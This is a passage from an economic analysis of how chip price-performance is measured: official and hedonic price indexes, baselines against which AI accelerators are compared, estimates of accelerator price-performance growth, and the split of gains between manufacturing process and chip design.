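The 42 percent also should not be compared with an accelerator trend because *b* is between 2.6 and 2.9 in Byrne and colleagues' equations for 2009 to 2013, so a gain in performance counts for far more than it would in a performance-per-dollar figure. Figures from Adams and Sawyer allow a simpler check. The average PassMark benchmark score of Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Performance therefore grew 11.5 percent a year at a roughly constant price, which is equivalent to a price fall of about 10 percent a year. Processors priced between $300 and $399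 improved at almost the same rate.

This check covers a longer period, and the mix of models within a price range can change. Still, it suggests that 6 percent was too slow and 42 percent is much too fast for a performance-per-dollar baseline.

### The official indexes now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official producer price indexes, has since adopted its own hedonic method, described in *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018). The method compares desktop processors across two neighboring quarters. Its equation always includes the PassMark score, along with whichever characteristics best predict the prices of chips held back from the estimation. The first result was a price increase of 0.7 percent, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so prices could easily have fallen by several percent.

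These estimates are noisy because few processors enter or leave the market each quarter. In one pair of quarters in 2017, 13 Intel processors left, 12 entered, and none of the other 79 changed price. Adams and Sawyer simulated markets like this one to compare hedonic methods. In small samples, a simple equation like the bureau's came closest to the benchmarks, even when a benchmark used a different formula. Its estimates vary less from sample to sample than those of more flexible methods but may be more biased.

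The method changed again in 2024, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) sets out. The equation predicts the logarithm of a price, and converting such predictions back into dollars introduces an error if prices have become more or less spread out around them. To correct for this, the bureau takes the exponential of each chip's error term and averages the results for each quarter, which gives a number τ. The estimated price change is then

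*e^d × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1*

instead of *e^d − 1*. If *d* is −0.05, the old formula gives a fall of 4.9 percent. If τ also drops from 1.03 to 1.02, the new formula gives a fall of 5.8 percent. If τ stays the same, the correction has no effect. It applies to desktop, notebook and server processors, and it leaves open the more important question of which measures of quality to include.

The published indexes have fallen slowly in recent years. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the series for semiconductors fell from 35.6 in January 2017 to 29.6 in April 2026, with December 1998 as 100. That is a decline of 2 percent a year. The bureau's series for microprocessors alone ended in March 2015.

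A longer series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing*, shows the price of US chipmakers' output falling by about 14 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. The bureau's later figures show a decline of about 3 percent a year from 2017 to 2022.

Official series with similar names can also move very differently. A Bureau of Labor Statistics index that covers semiconductors together with other electronic components rose 12 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, while the index for semiconductors alone rose 1.5 percent. By September 2026, the broader index was at 75.3, 23 percent above its December level. A forecaster who used it as the baseline would conclude that general chip progress had reversed.

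Semiconductor prices may appear to fall slowly partly because producer price indexes miss some quality gains. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) compares producer and import price indexes with consumer price indexes for the same kinds of goods. For durable goods, annual price changes are 2.6 percentage points higher in the producer and import indexes. The difference is largest for goods that need the most quality adjustment, which suggests that the consumer indexes capture more of the improvement. If the same correction applied to semiconductors, the recent decline of 2 percent a year would become 4.6 percent.

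That is only a rough guide, because households rarely buy bare chips and consumer prices include retail and shipping margins. The correction is also unlikely to remove the slowdown. Atalay and colleagues report that productivity growth in computer and electronics manufacturing fell from 7.4 percent a year in 1997–2009 to 1.2 percent in 2009–23, and they find that mismeasurement in manufacturing was slightly larger before 2009 than afterward.

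### Indexes that fall too fast

Consumer indexes are a good standard only if they don't exaggerate quality gains themselves. *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?* (Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler, 2024), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, argues that some indexes for high-tech goods exaggerate them. The problem arises in chained indexes, which measure price changes over many years by linking short comparisons. Each comparison holds quality constant, but at a different level from the one before, so the total price change can still include some quality change.

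An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the average chip's performance doubles every year, while the price of a chip with the first year's average performance stays the same. Buyers pay a premium for each doubling above that level, which is 100 log points in year one, 90 in year two and 50 in year three. A direct comparison of years one and three uses the average quality of the two years, which is one doubling above the starting level. The premium for that doubling fell by 50 log points, so the price of a chip at that level fell by the same amount.

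A chained index first compares years one and two at half a doubling, which gives a fall of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. It then compares years two and three at one and a half doublings, for a fall of 1.5 × 40 = 60 points. The total is 65 points, although the prices are the same. If the premium had shrunk by the same amount each year, the two methods would have given the same total.

Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler used store sales of six kinds of consumer electronics to compare chained price indexes with a benchmark. The benchmark was a regression that covers all periods at once and gives each product its own fixed level of quality, which Diewert and Shimizu (2026) describe as treating the product itself as the ultimate characteristic. For fast-improving goods such as televisions and computers, the chained indexes fell faster than the benchmark. *When Do Chained Deflators for IT Goods Overstate Quality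 Change?* (Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler 2026) reports the same result in 9 of 12 categories across three studies.

This evidence is a reason for caution about the 42 percent figure, though it doesn't show that chip indexes have the same problem. Byrne and colleagues also linked yearly comparisons, and their estimates of *b* ranged from 0.9 to almost 4. They had no sales data either, so they weighted every model equally. Aizcorbe and Pho's *Differences in Hedonic and Matched-Model Price Indexes* suggests that unweighted hedonic indexes tend to fall faster than indexes weighted by sales.

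### Memory, wafers and transistors

Baselines in physical units need less statistical adjustment. The simplest is the price of memory per bit, since one stored bit is much like another. But this measure doesn't account for speed, so a gigabyte of HBM counts the same as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices are also too volatile to show the underlying trend over a few years, as their rise in 2026 demonstrated. Flamm finds that the price of standard computer memory fell considerably faster than 20 percent a year before 1985, and that declines have since slowed.

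A foundry's wafer price is what a chip designer pays for processed silicon. It helps estimate what an accelerator costs to make, but on its own it is a poor measure of progress, because a wafer from a newer node costs more and holds more transistors. A price index that tracks each node separately has the same weakness as a matched-model index for processors. It stays flat if the foundry never cuts the price of its old nodes, even when a new node makes transistors cheaper.

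Dividing the wafer price by the number of working transistors on the wafer solves this problem. The result is the price a chip designer pays per transistor. For a company that makes its own chips, such as Intel, the equivalent is the processing cost per transistor. According to Intel's figures, this cost fell by about 17 percent a year from 2002 to 2014.

Flamm attributes much of the earlier stability in processing costs to periodic increases in wafer size, which offset the higher cost of new nodes. The last increase, to 300 millimeters, came around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimeter wafers at the 22-nanometer node, which Intel adopted in 2012, but they had not arrived by 2020.

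Density gains have become smaller too, at about 15 percent for TSMC's 2-nanometer node. If a wafer cost the same as before and had the same share of working chips, each transistor would be 13 percent cheaper. The saving would fall to 4 percent if the wafer cost 10 percent more, and transistors would become more expensive if it cost over 15 percent more. Cost per transistor also excludes gains from chip design.

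### When the baseline contains accelerators

An index of all chips partly contains the product that the forecaster wants to compare with it. Industry statistics often put accelerators in a residual category such as "other logic," together with many unrelated chips. If accelerators have a weight *w* in the baseline, and *A* and *O* are the growth rates of price-performance for accelerators and other chips in log points, then

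*baseline = w × A + (1 − w) × O*

*measured gap = A − baseline = (1 − w) × (A − O)*

Suppose accelerators improve by 30 log points a year and other chips by 5, a difference of 25. If accelerators make up 20 percent of the baseline index, the index rises by 10 points a year and the measured gap between accelerators and the index is 20. If their weight rises to 50 percent, the measured gap shrinks to 12.5, although both kinds of chip are improving at the same rates as before. A forecaster who sees only the index might conclude that the rest of the industry was catching up.

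Dividing the measured gap by 1 − *w* recovers the true difference if the forecaster knows the accelerators' weight in that particular index. Their share of worldwide chip revenue can be a poor estimate of this weight. For instance, the US producer price index covers US production, so it mostly excludes accelerators made in Taiwan.

Accelerators can affect a baseline even when it excludes them, because their makers compete for memory and manufacturing capacity, which can raise the prices that other buyers pay. The baseline then improves more slowly, and the gap between it and accelerators widens with no change in accelerator technology. A baseline from before the AI boom avoids most of this effect, but it is out of date.

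### A rule for choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline matters when a forecaster expects general progress to speed up or slow down. If past trends continue, it doesn't affect the forecast, because adding a gap of 35 percentage points to a baseline growing by 2 percent gives the same 37 percent as adding 21 points to a baseline growing by 16 percent. The table shows how the forecast changes from the 37 percent accelerator trend if the baseline's growth halves while the gap stays constant.

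| Baseline | Period | Growth in price-performance | Accelerator gap | Accelerator growth if baseline growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official semiconductor index | 2017–26 | 2% | 35 points | 36% |
| Official microprocessor index | 2009–13 | 6% | 31 points | 34% |
| Intel processors at $200–299, PassMark | 2009–19 | 11.5% | 25.5 points | 31% |
| Hedonic processor index, characteristics | 2009–13 | 16% | 21 points | 29% |
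| Intel's cost per transistor | 2002–14 | 20% | 17 points | 27% |
| Hedonic processor index, SPEC scores | 2009–13 | 72% | −35 points | 1% |

Some of the variation comes from the different periods, but even among the three indexes for 2009 to 2013, the gap ranges from −35 to 31 points.

A forecaster should therefore choose the baseline that measures the kind of general progress whose future is in doubt. Cost per transistor suits a forecast about the end of transistor shrinking, while processor performance per dollar suits a comparison between accelerators and other processors. The baseline and the accelerator series should cover the same years, use the same inflation adjustment and assign the same value to a doubling of performance. The baseline should either exclude accelerators or give them a known weight.

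Few series meet all these conditions, so forecasters should report the gap under at least two baselines, preferably ones likely to err in opposite directions. The official semiconductor index probably misses some quality gains and so overstates the gap. Intel's cost per transistor comes from a period when transistors were shrinking faster, so it probably understates today's gap. Together they give a range of 17 to 35 points a year.

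## Measuring what a dollar of AI accelerator buys

The accelerator gap depends on both the baseline and the growth of accelerator price-performance. Published figures imply growth of 24 to 69 percent a year. The range is wide mainly because researchers use different prices and performance measures, include different chips, and weight them differently. Differences in inflation adjustment explain less of the range.

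### Finding a price

Nvidia usually doesn't publish official prices for its best accelerators, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices but consider them largely theoretical for these chips. They could not find a launch price for about a third of the GPUs in their dataset.

Reports of what buyers paid also vary. In the methodology for its chip sales data, Epoch AI lists H100 prices from $20,000 to $40,000. The best evidence on the average comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each.

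Some of the variation comes from whether the price includes the server. A 2023 estimate put the GPUs in an eight-GPU H100 server at $24,000 each and the whole server at about $34,000 per GPU. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and B300, mostly come in systems called GB200 and GB300, which add one general-purpose processor for every two GPUs. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs costs roughly $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, compared with $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 on its own.

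Including the server premium barely changes the growth rate, because the premium is similar for both generations, but using a chip price for one generation and a server price for the other changes it more. The GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's performance. At chip prices of $26,000 for the H100 and $37,000 for the GB200, it delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar. Comparing the H100's chip price with a GB200 rack price of $46,500 per GPU reduces that figure to 1.4.

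Google and Amazon have used most of their accelerators themselves or rented them out, so their chips had no sale price. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays for a TPU by adding the cost of producing it to the profit margin of Broadcom, which handles its physical design and orders its production. This procurement cost leaves out the margin Google would charge an outside buyer. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but some of that advantage comes from comparing Google's cost with the GB300's price.

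### Operations, bits and sparsity

The choice of performance measure can matter even more than the price. "Huang's law," a trend named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares GPU generations at the lowest precision each one supports. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 runs from the 2016 P100, at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, to the 2024 B200, at 20,000 trillion in FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate this growth at 138 percent a year.

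A factor of four in this comparison comes from using a quarter as many bits. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that raises peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without either, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84 percent a year. These figures don't account for the B200's higher price.

In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) study when it will be cheaper to regenerate an AI image on request than to store it. They estimate that the price of a trillion operations per second falls by 30 percent a year in FP16, and by 41 percent a year at the lowest precision each chip supports, which includes the gain from shorter formats. These rates are equivalent to price-performance growth of 43 and 69 percent a year.

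Shorter number formats can explain the whole difference between 43 percent annual growth, the FP16 trend, and 70 percent. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip about four times as fast, which is equivalent to 19 percent a year over the eight years between the P100 and the B200. Combining this with the FP16 trend gives 1.43 × 1.19 = 1.70, or growth of 70 percent a year. Zheng and colleagues use the slower FP16 trend in their own projections.

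Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits removes this effect only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. The B300 is an exception because its speed roughly triples, from 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 to 14,000 trillion in FP4, according to specifications cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its score therefore rises from 36,000 trillion bit-operations per second in FP8 to 56,000 trillion in FP4. Developers who need 8 or 16 bits get none of this gain.

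Peak operations also leave out memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that includes both, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For the same spending, the growth factor for performance per dollar would be 1.8 times as large using the index as using 8-bit capacity.

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

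Epoch AI's August 2026 series measures how much performance buyers got for each dollar they spent on new accelerators. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, for each quarter from 2023 through 2025. The formula is

*performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)*

Performance is in bit-operations per second, and prices are in 2025 dollars. The result is an average weighted by each chip's share of spending, so Nvidia's GPUs dominate it, and a chip that offers excellent value but sells in small numbers has little effect.

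Fitting an exponential trend to the 12 quarters gives price-performance growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. But price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, shows this shift.

| Quarter | Total spending | Share spent on H100 and H200 | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
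|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

The first and last quarters alone suggest slower growth. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second to 1.4 × 10¹², a factor of 2.5. The two quarters are 2.75 years apart, so the growth rate is

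*2.5^(1 ÷ 2.75) − 1 = 40 percent a year*

The fitted trend line triples over the same period. It starts 22 percent below the actual figure for the first quarter, because the series was nearly flat in 2023 and the line has to be steep enough to fit the later quarters. It ends 8 percent below the last actual figure.

The first quarter of 2023 is also an unusual starting point. Buyers spent little that quarter, and 31 percent of the spending went to a mix of less common chips that offered better value than the H100. Average performance per dollar was 6 percent lower one quarter later. From then to the end of 2025, it rose 48 percent a year, close to the fitted trend.

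### How much of the gain comes from switching chips

Nearly all of the measured gain comes from buyers switching to better chips, partly because Epoch AI assigns most chips a single price for the whole period. The exception is the combined line for the H100 and H200, which falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25 percent between the first and last quarters, or 8 percent a year. A matched-model index based on these prices would record little more than the H100's price cuts and would miss the move to Blackwell. Epoch AI's series, however, misses any price cuts on other old chips.

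Because the series depends on buyers switching between chips, it can speed up or slow down with no change in technology. In early 2025, buyers in China were spending $4.4 billion a quarter on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export controls. The H20 offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar and lowered the average by 9 percent. That effect disappeared after the US banned H20 exports in April.

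TPUs could have the opposite effect. Google's TPU v6e received 3 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025. If it had received 20 percent, with the rest divided among the other chips as before, average performance per dollar would have been 27 percent higher, even though no chip had improved. Such a shift is plausible in later quarters, since Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments grew by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

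So far, however, pricing Google's and Amazon's chips at cost has hardly affected the growth rate. The fitted trend is 48 percent a year instead of 49 when only the five Nvidia product lines that Epoch AI lists separately are included.

The GB300 affects the fitted trend much more. Its performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data is consistent with its FP4 score but much too high for its FP8 score. Lowering its performance to the FP8 level reduces the trend from 49 to 40 percent a year. At FP8, the GB300 offers less performance per dollar than the GB200, though it has more memory.

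Errors in prices could push the estimate the other way. By dividing Nvidia's revenue by price, Epoch AI estimates that the company sold 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Huang gave a figure of 3 million. If overestimated prices explained the whole difference, the fitted trend would be about 57 percent a year. Epoch AI suggests other explanations, such as sales of cheaper Blackwell versions or mistakes in splitting revenue between generations.

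The 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent includes both of these alternatives, but it comes from resampling the data, so it reflects only how much the quarters scatter around the trend. The 12 quarters are also not independent observations of progress, because the series covers essentially one change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell. Growth fell to 2.5 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell already accounted for most spending. A forecast for the next few years therefore depends heavily on when the next generation starts selling in volume and what it costs.

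### Trends across many generations

A longer series is less sensitive to the timing of any one generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, and had launch prices for 68 of them. They fit the equation

*log of performance per dollar = a + b × year*

and convert the slope into annual growth of *e^b − 1*. For FP16, *b* is about 0.342, which gives growth of 40.8 percent a year. For FP32, growth is 31.3 percent a year. These figures ignore sparsity, which would raise them to 49.7 and 39.6 percent. The first of these nearly matches Epoch AI's 49 percent, but only by coincidence, since Epoch AI's gain at the end of the period comes partly from FP4.

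Even a series with a fixed number format can include gains from shorter formats. Nvidia's data-center GPUs had no hardware support for FP16 before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speeds for earlier chips in their FP16 series. This fairly describes what buyers could do with those chips, but it means the FP16 trend includes the one-time gain from moving from 32 bits to 16.

The sample counts every GPU with a known price equally, no matter how many Nvidia sold, and counts variants of the same model separately. A series weighted by spending has the opposite weakness. Choosing only the best GPU of each year gives the 37 percent used earlier as the accelerator trend. The best GPUs improved faster than the average GPU, but their prices rose faster still.

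Del Sozzo and colleagues also compare their results with earlier ones, including an Epoch AI estimate of 30 percent a year for both FP16 and FP32. That estimate covered about 170 devices from many makers. Because it tracked Tensor Cores separately from ordinary cores, it missed the jump in speed when buyers switched to Tensor Cores. Whether to include that jump depends on whether the aim is to measure what buyers have gained or to forecast future gains, because Nvidia can introduce Tensor Cores only once.

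The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found that the price per unit of FP32 performance fell by about 24 percent a year, equivalent to 32 percent annual growth in price-performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this sample included gaming and laptop GPUs and left out Tensor Cores. Baily and colleagues also report that performance rose by an average of 23 percent a year while prices fell by 1 percent. Those two rates imply that price-performance grew by only 24 percent a year.

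### Comparing two chips

The simplest way to estimate a long-run trend is to compare an old flagship with a new one. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. It is therefore about 37 times as cost-effective (200 ÷ 5.5 gives 36 because the published figures are rounded). Over nine years, this is growth of

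*37^(1 ÷ 9) − 1 = 49 percent a year*

This result also depends on FP4. In FP16, the newer chip is only about 120 times as fast, so it delivers about 22 times as much performance per dollar. That is growth of 41 percent a year, almost exactly the FP16 trend of Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Such comparisons are also sensitive to the choice of the first chip. To illustrate the price decline, Zheng and colleagues cite a cost of $92 per trillion FP16 operations per second for the 2017 V100 and $16 for the B200. Between these two chips, price-performance grew 28 percent a year, compared with 43 percent in their fitted trend.

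The P100 seems to explain much of the difference. It is in Zheng and colleagues' sample, and at its launch price of $5,700 it cost about $300 per trillion operations per second. From the P100 to the B200, performance per dollar grew 44 percent a year. The cost fell by more than two-thirds in one year because the V100 was the first GPU with Tensor Cores. A trend that starts in 2016 averages this jump over less than a decade, and extending it assumes that improvements of the same size will keep arriving.

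### Adjusting for inflation

Most researchers who adjust accelerator prices for inflation use consumer prices. No comprehensive price index exists for AI goods and services, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses FP32 performance. Consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI instead used a producer price index for the data industry in its older measure of leading Nvidia hardware.

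Adjusting for inflation raises the growth rate, because a constant dollar price is a falling real price when other prices rise. Epoch AI's rate is 45 percent without the adjustment and 49 percent with it. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust for inflation. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, their FP16 rate of 40.8 percent would rise to about 44 percent (1.408 × 1.025 ≈ 1.44).

A forecaster could also deflate accelerator prices by a price index for chips in general. The official US semiconductor index has been falling by about 2 percent a year, so 45 percent growth would become 1.45 × 0.98 = 1.42, or 42 percent. This result measures growth relative to other chips, so it is already a version of the accelerator gap, and subtracting a chip baseline from it would count general progress twice.

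### A cross-check from total spending

Total computing capacity and total spending offer a rough check on these estimates. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate both for the United States. They convert the electricity that AI data centers use into operating hours for each type of chip, then multiply those hours by hourly rental rates.

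They find that capacity grew by over 200 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and spending by over 140 percent. Capacity therefore multiplied by about 3.0 each year and spending by about 2.4, so computing per dollar grew by about 25 percent a year. Their more precise figures give 27 percent for 2024 and 30 percent for 2025, an average of 29 percent.

This is much lower than Epoch AI's 49 percent, but Korinek and McKelvey average over all the chips in use, including those bought in earlier years, so their figure reacts slowly to a new generation. A similar calculation from Epoch AI's data, adding up all purchases since the start of 2023, gives growth of 35 percent a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. For new purchases alone, growth over those two years was 61 percent.

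Korinek and McKelvey also hold each chip's rental rate constant over time, so their calculation excludes price cuts on existing chips. Their result supports the general finding that computing became cheaper, but it can't show whether the right figure for new chips is 40 or 50 percent.

It also isn't fully independent evidence, because its chip speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware database. Our World in Data uses the same database, as do Zheng and colleagues, and Del Sozzo and colleagues used it as one source of prices. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note from July, also uses the database to plot the falling cost of leading GPUs by release date, but doesn't give a growth rate. Agreement among these sources is therefore weak evidence that the underlying prices are right.

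### Which estimate to use

| Estimate | Chips | Performance measure | Annual growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs, 2016–24 | Lowest precision supported | 69% |
| Epoch AI, fitted trend | New purchases, 2023–25 | Operations × bits | 49% |
| Epoch AI, two chips | P100 and GB300, 2016–25 | Operations × bits | 49% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs, 2016–24 | FP16 | 43% |
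| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–25 | FP16 | 41% |
| Epoch AI, first and last quarters | New purchases, 2023–25 | Operations × bits | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU of each year, 2007–25 | FP16 | 37% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–25 | FP32 | 31% |
| Epoch AI, older estimate | About 170 devices | FP16 or FP32 | 30% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | US chips in use, 2023–25 | Computing capacity | 29% |
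| Baily and colleagues | GPUs of all classes | FP32 without Tensor Cores | 24–32% |

The spending-weighted series is the best starting point for estimating what an AI company's budget will buy over the next year or two, because it reflects the chips that companies buy. For a company that works mostly in 8 or 16 bits, the version that excludes the GB300's extra FP4 speed is a better fit. That version grows by 40 percent a year. For a company that designs its own chips, procurement costs are more relevant than Nvidia's prices.

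For forecasts of five years or more, the FP16 trend of Del Sozzo and colleagues is a better guide, since it covers many generations and doesn't assume that chips will keep using fewer bits. The FP32 trend suits scientific work that needs more precision. Forecasters predicting the computing capacity of all the chips in use should add up purchases over several years and subtract retired chips, because the average chip in use improves later than the average new one.

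The choice of accelerator trend also changes the accelerator gap. Measured against the official semiconductor index's 2 percent a year, the gap is 43 percentage points with Epoch AI's rate before inflation, 39 with the FP16 trend and 29 with the FP32 trend. Only Epoch AI's series falls entirely within the years that the 2 percent figure covers, but it also depends most on a single generation of chips.

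## Splitting performance gains between manufacturing process and chip design

Accelerators have improved partly because the manufacturing process improved, which helps other chips too, and partly because designers adapted accelerators to neural networks. If the process stops improving, accelerators should still improve through design, but more slowly. Estimating how much more slowly requires dividing past gains between process and design.

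### Adding up gains with logarithms

Performance gains multiply, but their logarithms add up, as in the earlier breakdown of price changes. Each source therefore has a share of

*share = ln(factor from that source) ÷ ln(total factor)*

If a new process makes a chip 2 times as fast and a better design makes it another 3 times as fast, the chip is 6 times as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, process accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.69 ÷ 1.79 = 39 percent of the gain, and design accounts for the other 61 percent. Dividing each factor's logarithm by the number of years gives its contribution in log points per year.

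### Dally's breakdown

The best-known breakdown for accelerators comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The log shares below follow from his factors.

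| Source of gain | Factor over 10 years, to the H100 | Log share | Factor over 12 years, to the B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Two dies instead of one | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 4,800 | 100% |

The later factors multiply to 4,800, close to the 5,000-fold gain that Dally reports. In both versions, improvements in the manufacturing process raise performance by 9.6 percent a year, while total performance roughly doubles every year.

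The gain from smaller number formats is large because a multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits in each cuts the work to about a quarter. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one takes 1.1.

The "complex instructions" are mainly those for Tensor Cores. Before a chip calculates, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and load the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the older chips used most of their energy on overhead. One Tensor Core instruction uses 110 picojoules to perform 64 multiply-adds, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. The energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to 140 ÷ 64 = 2.2, a factor of 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

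To use sparsity, developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns) in a trained network to zero, then retrain the rest to make up for the lost accuracy. The chip skips the zeros and does half the work.

In a talk for the National University of Singapore's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explained that he measured the process factor by performance per watt. He found a threefold gain between the 28-nanometer node of the K20X and the 4-nanometer node of the B200. Going by the node names, one would expect a sevenfold gain.

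### Huang's law

People often call this trend Huang's law, a name that Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog, credits to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. They disagree about how fast the trend is. A 2020 Wall Street Journal column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, defined the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, which is at least 41 percent a year. The 2024 version described earlier works out to 138 percent a year.

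Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this version mixes number formats and rests on only five GPUs or GPU generations. The highest rate they find for a fixed format is 73 percent a year, for FP16 with sparsity, which is 65 percentage points below this version's rate. They consider mixing formats questionable for describing past progress and certainly wrong for predicting future progress, because the number of bits cannot plausibly keep falling. They also point out that the shorter formats have reduced functionality.

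### How reliable the shares are

Dally's breakdown comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in showing that its own designs matter more than TSMC's process. It also describes peak performance, not price-performance. Performance grew by 71 log points a year over the 12 years, but Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the launch prices of Nvidia's best GPUs rose by about 20 log points a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 50 log points, or 66 percent, a year, including all the gains from shorter number formats and sparsity.

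Dally's raw speeds still support a large role for design, even without his factors. By his account, Nvidia used a 16-nanometer process for both the P100 of 2016 and the Q8000 of 2018, yet peak speed rose from 21 trillion to 261 trillion operations per second. The K20X and its successor, the M40, also shared a node, and the M40 was 1.7 times as fast. Together, these two steps account for 44 percent of the ten-year gain on a log scale. New nodes can therefore explain at most 56 percent, unless manufacturing improved substantially within a node.

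The split between process and number formats is less certain. Dally's factor of 16 for going from 32 bits to 8 assumes that each halving quadruples performance, but Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that halving the bits on a given chip usually only doubles performance. At that rate, formats contributed a factor of 4, or 20 percent of the log gain instead of 40 percent. The remaining factor of 4 then has to come from elsewhere, such as fitting more arithmetic circuits on the chip.

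Both rules are defensible. Dally's describes the resources the arithmetic requires, and the doubling rule describes what users gain by switching formats on a finished chip. Dally's factor only doubles between the H100 and the B200, when formats went from 8 bits to 4. If the missing factor of 4 came entirely from the denser transistors of new nodes, the process would have contributed a factor of 10 instead of 2.5. Its share of the total gain, measured in logarithms, would rise from 13 to 33 percent, and its annual contribution from 10 to 26 percent.

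Larger chips and higher power also explain part of the gain. In the Singapore talk, Dally said that the 5,000-fold improvement is "really 2,500" because the B200 consists of two dies. The second die also has to be manufactured, so it adds much less to performance per dollar than to performance. His slides show only a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. Using two dies explains one doubling of power, and running more power through each die explains the other. Dally doesn't list the higher power per die separately, so his other factors must include its effect.

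### Why process and design are hard to separate

A matrix unit is made of transistors, so its benefit depends on how many transistors the designer can use. The shares of the gain credited to manufacturing process and chip design therefore depend on which one a forecaster counts first.

Suppose moving an old design to a new process makes it 2 times as fast. Adding matrix units on the old process makes it 3 times as fast, because few of them fit. Doing both makes it 12 times as fast, because the new process leaves room for many more units. If we count process first, we credit it with a factor of 2 and design with the remaining 6. If we count design first, we credit it with a factor of 3 and process with the remaining 4. Process then accounts for 28 percent of the log gain in the first case and 56 percent in the second.

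Neither order is correct in general. Averaging the two gives 42 percent, which is a reasonable summary of the past, but a forecaster needs to know what happens if process gains stop. Future matrix units would then have to fit within the existing number of transistors, so design gains would slow too. Removing only the process share from the trend would therefore make the forecast too high.

Design gains can also spread to other chips. AMD added matrix units to its data-center GPUs in 2020, and Intel followed in 2022. Intel also includes small neural processors in its general-purpose CPUs. As other chips adopt these techniques, gains once specific to accelerators become part of the baseline.

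### Dividing out the process: "The Accelerator Wall"

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) presents a more systematic way to separate the two sources. It estimates how fast a chip should be from its physical properties alone, and treats any further improvement as the result of design:

*design gain = total gain ÷ gain expected from physical properties*

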